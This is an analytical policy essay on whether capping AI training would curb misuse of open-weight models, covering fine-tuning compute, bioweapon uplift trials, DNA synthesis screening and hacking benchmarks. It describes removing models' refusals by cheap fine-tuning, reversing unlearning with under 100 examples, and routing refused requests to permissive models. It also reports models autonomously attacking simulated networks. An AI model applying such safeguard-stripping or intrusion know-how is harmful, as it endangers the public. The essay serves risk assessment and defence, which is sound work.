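Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to quantify such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Different techniques improve scores on different tests, so the researchers converted each improvement into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses a technique and then scores as well as a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP without it, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

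Most of the techniques studied improved a model as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Researchers taught one small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools for about 0.1% of its training cost. It then answered questions about facts, mathematics and dates better than a model trained with 20 times as much computation. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt required no training, and on one language test it helped more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would.

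Combining techniques can also increase the gain. Fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts produced a gain of more than 67 on mathematics tests. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the gain on two of the tests exceeded 2,000, though answering took at least 64 times as much computation.

These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments. A gain on one test also doesn't mean a model has improved at everything, as it usually would with more training. One widely used method of training models to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests.

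The figures also exaggerate what somebody could add to a downloaded model today, because developers now build most of these techniques into their models before release. For example, gpt-oss was already trained to browse the web and reason step by step when it was released. It would be more useful to estimate how much techniques not yet invented will add to weights that are already public.

At least one large gain since 2023 has come from training models to reason at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, this training improved early reasoning models' results on three science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation would have. Developers of open models soon learned to do the same. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers allow for such improvements with a safety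 buffer, applying protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous.

Letting a model work for longer also improves its results. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI found that models' success on short hacking tasks rose steadily with the number of tokens they could use. About 8% of the tasks needed 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. On a public set of software tasks, raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved results by about 25%. A tester who stops at a million tokens will therefore underestimate what someone who lets the model run longer can get from the same weights.

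A single user can have a model work through millions of tokens without much hardware. A model that uses 50 billion weights for each token needs about 10^18 FLOP to process 10 million tokens, which is 17 minutes of arithmetic for one H100. Real runs take longer, but a small machine can still finish in an afternoon.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns from extra inference, with scores levelling off beyond a certain number of tokens. Models trained with more computation do better at every inference budget. A weaker model needs roughly 25 times as much inference to match one trained with ten times as much computation. If that rate held, matching a model trained with a hundred times as much would take about 630 times the inference, but the levelling off suggests that a weaker model would often never match it.

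A criminal who needs one good answer could afford to pay 25 times as much for it, though a company with millions of customers could hardly do so for every answer. Fortunately for defenders, paying for more tokens helps smaller models least on long, difficult tasks, where it would probably matter most. Larger models gain more from each extra token on those tasks, while smaller ones gain more on easy tasks.

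### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

Since training takes about three times the two operations per weight that inference does, the computation needed for fine-tuning is about

6 × active weights × tokens,

where the active weights are those the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Take a model with 5×10^10 active weights and a training set of 10^7 tokens, about as much text as 75 long novels. Going through it once takes 6 × 5×10^10 × 10^7 = 3×10^18 FLOP. The MIRI draft starts monitoring at 10^22, more than 3,000 times higher. Going through the text ten times would still leave the total more than 300 times below that level.

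| Text used to fine-tune this model | Computation | Time on sixteen H100s | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples of 1,000 tokens | 3×10^16 FLOP | 2 seconds | None |
| 10 million tokens | 3×10^18 FLOP | 3 minutes | None |
| 1 billion tokens | 3×10^20 FLOP | 5 hours | None |
| 33 billion tokens | 10^22 FLOP | A week | Approval and monitoring above this |
| 333 billion tokens | 10^23 FLOP | Ten weeks | Prohibited above this |

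The times assume efficient use of the chips, and the formula covers only the training itself. Methods that have the model generate and practise on its own answers need more computation. Neither point affects the result for small jobs, because the gap is so large. Any limit on computation low enough to cover the removal of refusals would also cover a student's homework.

The MIRI draft covers fine-tuning in principle. It defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights, and counts all further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, even if it continues the original pre-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only the MIRI draft sets a fixed limit for post-training.

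That limit would stop some serious projects. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3×10^24 FLOP and R1 at about 4×10^24. Both estimates are rounded, so the difference between them is a poor measure of the extra training, but even a fifth of that difference would be twice what the draft allows. The limit would also stop anyone from adding a large new body of knowledge to an old model by training it on hundreds of billions of tokens.

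It would also restrict the kind of attacker OpenAI imagined. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, $1 million buys about 330,000 hours, enough for roughly 1.2×10^24 FLOP, which is twelve times the limit. Reaching the limit would cost around $84,000. In practice, waiting and generating text would use up many of those hours, so a $1 million project might perform far fewer operations. Still, an attacker with millions to spend couldn't legally use most of the money on one old model, and an illegal project would have to avoid any rented cluster under inspection.

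Distillation could still spread post-training breakthroughs that are already public, such as R1's, so the limit would do more to prevent new breakthroughs than to stop the spread of existing ones.

The draft's definitions and its article on training don't specify whether the computation from several runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, a developer could do 9×10^21 FLOP of training, stop, and start again from the result without needing approval. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a rule that closes this gap by adding the computation used in fine-tuning to the computation used to train the original model. But gpt-oss took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train, which already exceeds MIRI's limit of 10^24, so under that rule a hospital that adapted it to summarise patients' notes would be breaking the law. Aguirre's own limit is 10^27, which fine-tuning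 a model like gpt-oss would never approach. A simpler fix would be to add up only the training done after the agreement took effect.

None of these limits covers better prompting, tools or longer runs. The drafters worry about an invention that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, because it could arrive with little warning. They are right to worry, since such an invention would improve every copy of every released model whose owner learned of it, and each owner could keep it secret.

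### Weights that resist tampering

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Researchers have tried to protect open models better, either by training a finished model to resist harmful fine-tuning or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

Attempts to train finished models to resist tampering have gone badly so far. Much of this work uses "unlearning", which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that attackers can reverse these techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. At a thousand tokens each, that is under 100,000 tokens, which corresponds to the top row of the table above.

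Filtering the training data looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested whether removing text on dangerous subjects before training makes open models harder to misuse. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subjects related to biological risk and took less than 1% of the computation used to train them. It also removed many harmless documents. A research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, called data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

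These endorsements are not separate confirmations of the result, because Casper is the first author of *Open Technical Problems*, a lead writer of the Singapore agenda and a member of the writing group for the Key Update, though all three had many other contributors.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

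This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half the biology text can still learn a fact from the half that remains. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that the details of filtering matter, but developers often don't publish how much they removed, which makes their results hard to compare.

Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, or for simple behaviour such as producing offensive text. Hacking is a particularly hard case, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers, and strong programming skills are among the most valuable things a developer can sell. A dangerous ability might also emerge from data that looked harmless. Developers may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, when the only remedy is to start again.

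Even if filtering keeps a model from learning a subject, the model can read about it once someone connects it to a search engine. Browsing was one of the two main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology. Filtering should therefore protect best against information that is hard to find online, or that takes more than a few pages of reading to apply.

*Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. The level at which monitoring starts under the MIRI draft can be used to estimate how burdensome. For the model in the example above, a safeguard that took 33 billion tokens to undo would force an attacker past that level. A safeguard that fails after 100 examples falls short of this by a factor of more than 300,000.

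A cap could make filtering easier to require. Under the draft, inspectors would already see the training data for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and could refuse to approve any run whose developer hadn't filtered the data. That would affect only new models, because no developer can filter the training data of a model that other people already have. A filtered model gives no protection while people can download an unfiltered one of equal ability, so filtering would help only once new models overtook the old ones, which could take a year or more under a cap. Even then, an attacker could use a new model for general reasoning and an old one for the biology that its developer never removed.

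## Biological weapons

Nearly all the deaths expected in the 2025 post on open-weight releases would come from an engineered pandemic. A training cap protects people from such an attack only if the models anyone can already download would help little with it. The most direct evidence is a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025, in which novices with the best chatbots of the day did about as well as novices with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and open-weight models have since caught up with those chatbots.

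### The stages of an attack

Someone who wanted to start an outbreak would have to learn what to make and how, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and release the pathogen so that it infected people.

| Stage | Where a language model could matter | Obstacles that don't depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explaining research, planning, correcting mistakes | Few, because much of the information is public |
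| Materials | Working out what the project needs | Suppliers who check orders and customers |
| Laboratory work | Advising when an experiment fails | Hands-on skill, a working laboratory, time |
| Release | General planning | Disease surveillance, vaccines, protective equipment |

A failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the chances of passing each stage multiply together. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a one-in-ten chance at each of the four stages, or one in 10,000 overall. A model that made success at one stage certain would raise the overall chance to one in 1,000, while a model that doubled the chance at every stage would raise it to one in 625. Modest help at every stage can therefore matter more than a large improvement at one.

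People disagree most about the laboratory work. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. If a chatbot can replace the experienced colleague who usually teaches this, many more people could attempt the work, but otherwise most novices would still get stuck, even with all the textbook knowledge a model can provide.

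### Tests of what models know

The easiest evidence to gather comes from testing models' knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting of complicated laboratory work with viruses. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

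The test leaves out openly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of whether a model could help somebody carry out a misuse from start to finish. Beam's developer also uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts picked for their potential use in weapons. Scores from different developers may not be comparable. Beam's developer took a 279-question version of the virology test and dropped the 172 questions that need images, leaving 107, while the survey describes a version with 322 questions.

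Knowledge tests are good for ruling out danger, because a model that knows little virology can't give a novice much useful advice. A tester can run them on every open model in an afternoon, with the models' refusals removed. Once models outscore experts, the tests no longer serve this purpose, because a model with a high score might greatly improve a novice's chances or barely change them. The questions are also written in an expert's vocabulary, so the tests don't measure whether a novice could notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and recognise a bad answer.

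### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge reaches people working in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They could use a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks.

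The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Staff taught everyone laboratory safety and gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

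The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks were the core steps: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

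The difference on the core sequence was far from statistically significant. The gap in cell culture fell just short of significance for the whole group (P = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025). People with access to models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in success on the other tasks.

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, which is very little data to draw a conclusion from. The confidence interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard calculation suggests that detecting a true 1.4-fold improvement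 four times out of five would take about 1,300 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. They turned to this analysis because so few people finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than a test they had planned. But the finer-grained results agree with it, since people with models were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

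The models' mistakes explain part of the result. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video can show techniques that are hard to describe in text. People who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

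It is harder to tell how far the result applies to a real attacker. Participants had a free laboratory, the right materials somewhere on the shelf and tasks simpler than real projects. These conditions made success easier for both groups, so the trial is a poor guide to how many novices would succeed on their own. It is a better guide to uplift, the difference a model makes, but it did not test whether a model helps with finding materials.

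Hong and colleagues' trial probably understates what a determined group could get from the same models. Participants had four hours' training in using AI and couldn't study outside the sessions. A group with a skilled prompter, a year to spend and software built for biology would have advantages that nobody in the trial had. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and note that specialised systems such as Biomni Lab have since become much better at analysing sequences, the task on which the trial's models fell short.

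Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk roughly predicts the result of this trial. The data don't confirm the claim, because they are also consistent with a 2.6-fold improvement. The experts and experienced forecasters whom the researchers surveyed were less accurate. On average, they expected 27% of the people with models to succeed, and 12% of the others. They overestimated the novices and, as far as the trial shows, the models. The funders have different interests, since the Frontier Model Forum is the industry body of the leading AI companies, while Sentinel Bio pays for work to prevent biological attacks. Neither had authority over the design.

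### The open models that match those in the trial

All the models in the trial were closed-weight. Participants started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. They also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, when the trial was nearly over.

OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, an open-weight model, matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests that same month. By early 2026 Kimi K2.5 was two points behind GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, and in July Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. These comparisons are of general ability, and a developer who filtered out most biology data might have a model that is strong at programming but poor at virology. However, OpenAI's filtering did not have that effect, and it would be unwise to assume that other developers filtered more.

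A person with a downloaded model therefore probably has at least as much help as the people in the trial did. The 1.4-fold estimate is best read as a rough figure for open models from about a year ago. It is more likely to be too low than too high for the best open models of late 2026, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers run more tests than they publish, but their decisions about safeguards show how they interpret the results. Anthropic added stricter protections against weapons work as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with creating novel ones, and it treats its strongest models as having reached the first. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5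 would significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) also distinguishes novices from sophisticated users. In tests, Anthropic's 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, so the company aimed their safeguards mostly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons. It says the evidence for its current models is no longer certain and it "cannot make that same assurance".

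The assurance about 2025 models plausibly extends to the open models that have matched them. It can't extend to Kimi K3 if K3 is about as capable in biology as the closed models that Anthropic now restricts. In that case, help that Anthropic thinks is unsafe to offer without strong filters is already available without any. Knowledge tests on K3 with its refusals removed could show whether it is that capable.

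These are Anthropic's judgements about its own products, and it has reasons both to play down a danger and to advertise how seriously it takes one. An outside group, SecureBio, did review the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to Homeland Security Newswire's news digest *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. SecureBio called it the first external review of its kind.

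Anthropic restricted Opus 4 as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices, not because it had found that it would. The trial then gave novices Opus 4 without much effect, but it couldn't rule out that the model helps them either, so the result doesn't make the decision wrong.

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter that says there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will meaningfully erode (quoted in Ossoff 2026, a US senator's letter to the White House). The signatories do not claim that the barriers have already gone.

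### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. The users were working scientists, not amateurs, and several worked in state-supported programmes. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm.

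In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform's developer had set it up to send a competitor's model any questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

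Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. The filters on stronger models limited this user to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help mostly clerical. In a third case, someone used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

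The last two cases, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were experts working on new molecules with plausible medical uses. Anthropic concludes that no filter can reliably distinguish good intentions from bad ones in such work, so developers should offer their strongest biology capabilities only to verified users. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports similar advice from Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former assistant secretary of defense, who wants only trusted researchers to have access.

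Verification works only for models that stay on a company's servers. The chikungunya platform already switched to a more permissive model when Claude refused, and a downloaded model would suit it even better because no company could cut off access. Anthropic describes a similar case outside biology, in which a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant had no effect on it.

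The effect of a freeze on such scientists depends on how much more Opus 5 helps them than the best model they can download. If Anthropic is right that weaker models gave mostly clerical help, the gap is worth preserving, and a freeze would preserve it for longer than continued competition would. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and outsiders can't check its interpretation of the cases because it withheld the names of the institutions, the techniques and some of the pathogens.

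Google reported that somebody had asked its Gemini model for a complete step-by-step guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic thinks people who state their intentions so openly are often not very sophisticated, so the attempts that look most alarming may matter least. A modified open model would give the same person an answer, and even if that answer was useless, the police would lose a lead.

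### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. Some predict a protein's shape, and others propose new proteins. Academic groups have published the weights of many of them. Because these tools can suggest molecules that don't exist in nature, they are more relevant to novel weapons than a chatbot that explains existing research.

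Biological AI tools are hard for a novice to use, since somebody has to choose the right one, prepare the data and judge the output. An AI agent might do some of that work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining agents with these tools may create abilities that don't show up when developers test either one alone, and may make misuse faster and more accessible. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher had already combined the two, using Claude to build a database of venom molecules and a system that generated improved versions of them. The stated goal was new painkillers, but the database also included molecules that paralyse.

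A training cap would do little about these tools, because the MIRI draft's exemptions for medical technology would probably cover many of them. A frozen language model could then become more useful to an attacker each year, because the tools it operates would keep improving. Narrower exemptions could exclude tools trained on dangerous pathogens, but they wouldn't affect tools that people have already downloaded.

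Even the best design has to be made into a physical molecule to be used, and most people who want custom DNA have to order it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order for researchers. A careful supplier checks each order against a database of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer before deciding whether to fill the order. This check applies whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Screening also affects attempts to obtain materials, the stage that Hong and colleagues left out of their trial.

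For years, screening DNA orders was voluntary. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier and belongs to an industry consortium with a common screening protocol, calls it largely an honour system (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from those that don't. A 2024 federal framework made screening a condition of government research money (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but in May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it.

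The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers have to do the following:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that a federal standards agency has verified
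- verify their customers
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must block any job that the verified software hasn't authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals, and a person who wants to cause a pandemic is unlikely to have a federal grant. A supplier that serves only customers the policy doesn't cover has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a later president could also revise the policy. Two bills in Congress would require every supplier to screen. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes the Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The AI company heads'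 June letter supports such a law, as do leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Industry support should make the bills easier to pass, but neither had become law when NTI wrote in mid-November.

Three specialists welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the standards agency will get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks a determined person could get around the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, and that there are many ways to alter an organism without ordering DNA. She wants more spending on vaccines and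 hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

AI also creates a problem for screening software, which mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats. Gammack warns that a design tool might change a dangerous sequence so much that it no longer resembles anything in the database but keeps its function. Evading screening this way takes skill today, but the possibility is a reason to update the software continually. A law that specified one screening method could soon be out of date.

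Screening coverage abroad is uneven. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers. According to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, so it presumably thinks the share is well below that now. It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if both targets were met, a persistent attacker would still have some suppliers to try, so Sentinel Bio wants policies that make it hard to predict which suppliers might let an order through.

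### Biological misuse after a freeze

Limits on future AI training would have little effect on crude poisonings, like the attack in India that Casper mentions.

Restraining frontier development would not remove whatever help a downloaded model gives a novice in making a known pathogen. For open models at the level of mid-2025, the trial's estimate, the participants' own opinion of the models and Anthropic's assessment of its older models all suggest a modest improvement from a very low starting point, though this evidence is weak. There is much less evidence for the best open models of late 2026. They know more, they can work for longer unaided, and specialised software corrects some of the mistakes that held the participants back. Their uplift could still be 1.4-fold or it could be several times that, and no measurement so far shows which.

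Trained scientists in state programmes would keep using models too. They need a model less than a novice does, since they already have laboratories and colleagues, but they can get more out of a strong one. A cap would limit them to the best models they could download or access covertly.

A freeze does most to prevent people from designing novel pathogens that they couldn't design without AI. Anthropic judged that even Mythos 5, which is not available to the general public, hadn't reached the point of enabling this, and it would be surprising if any open model had. The weak point of a freeze is biological design tools, which could bring the ability closer without any new language model.

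A trial using the Boston design could test the ceiling argument with today's best open model. It should measure progress through the steps as well as final success, because otherwise it would need thousands of participants. If people with the model finished at least three times as many tasks as people without it, the result would be outside the range Hong and colleagues estimated for 2025.

Screening is worth extending whatever the result of such a trial. If released models turn out to be dangerous, checks on materials are among the few defences left, and if they don't, a freeze gives governments time to finish extending screening. They would need that time because, under current American policy, a privately funded customer can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

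## Cyberattacks

Hackers don't need to order DNA or find a laboratory, so they face no close equivalent of the checks that slow a would-be bioterrorist. Hacking ability is also much easier to test, because researchers can have a model attack a simulated company network and measure how far it gets. By the end of 2026, such tests had shown that models anyone can download sometimes take over small, badly defended networks unaided, and that the best closed models can take over much better defended ones. A freeze could keep those stronger models behind their developers' controls for longer.

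### How far open models trail

The July 2026 study in which AISI found a lag of four to seven months used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each checking a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI graded 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years and eight for more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

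AISI tested the two open-weight models it thought most likely to lead. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models at hacking four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new. On this test, the upper figure of seven months fits GLM-5.2 but is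 too low for V4-Pro. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

The lag was longer in 2025, when AISI measured six to ten months in tests it didn't publish at the time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag in November 2025, when the open model Kimi K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, against 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which was then over five months old. CAISI's results for the summer of 2026 also agree with AISI's. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability equal to that of Opus 4.6.

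The open models were also cheaper to run. On the short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

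An attacker could therefore buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra runs would help an attacker who tries thousands of weakly protected targets and doesn't care which ones they break into. They wouldn't help against a network that V4-Pro can never break into, and on a live network every failed attempt might alert somebody.

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching them, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results probably overstate how well all the models would do against defended networks. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Those models' safeguards hardly interfered, though V4-Pro occasionally refused a task and the testers had to ask again.

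### Kimi K3 and the jump in April

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. Between those dates, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model is told about a flaw and scored on how far it gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome is full code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

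| Test, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 also completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, compared with six and seven of ten for the most capable closed models before it. CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

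K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so the table compares what the models can do. A criminal choosing between the public versions in July might have got more out of K3, simply because its safeguards would not have blocked the attempt.

The scores of 32% and 76% are consistent with a lag of only four to seven months because the two studies measured different things. AISI measured how old a closed model has to be before an open one matches it, while the joint assessment compared models available at the same time. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open models in July were about level with closed models from the previous winter, before those jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3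 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also treats the results as consistent, and suggests that K3 may have learned little hacking from Claude because Anthropic's filters block answers about it.

AISI had warned that its estimate of how far open models lag could not predict whether they would repeat the April jump. K3 has partly repeated it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step hacking test, and K3 finished it about three months later. K3 was less reliable, however, succeeding in one of ten runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview first succeeded in three of ten runs and a newer version in six, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in three. Ten runs is a small sample, and K3's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

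The strongest open model isn't necessarily the one that matters most for misuse. TechInformed reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the 1.28 terabytes that sixteen H100s can hold. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could legally run K3 at that level of compression on unmonitored chips, but the next important open model was much smaller.

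### Tests since August

On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners and then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. At one byte per weight, the model's 320 billion weights fit on four H100s.

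According to its model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvements came from post-training. Scores on benchmarks for exploiting security flaws more than doubled in two months, and Z.ai says that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. If that doubling applies to ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would score around 50%, up from GLM-5.2's 24%.

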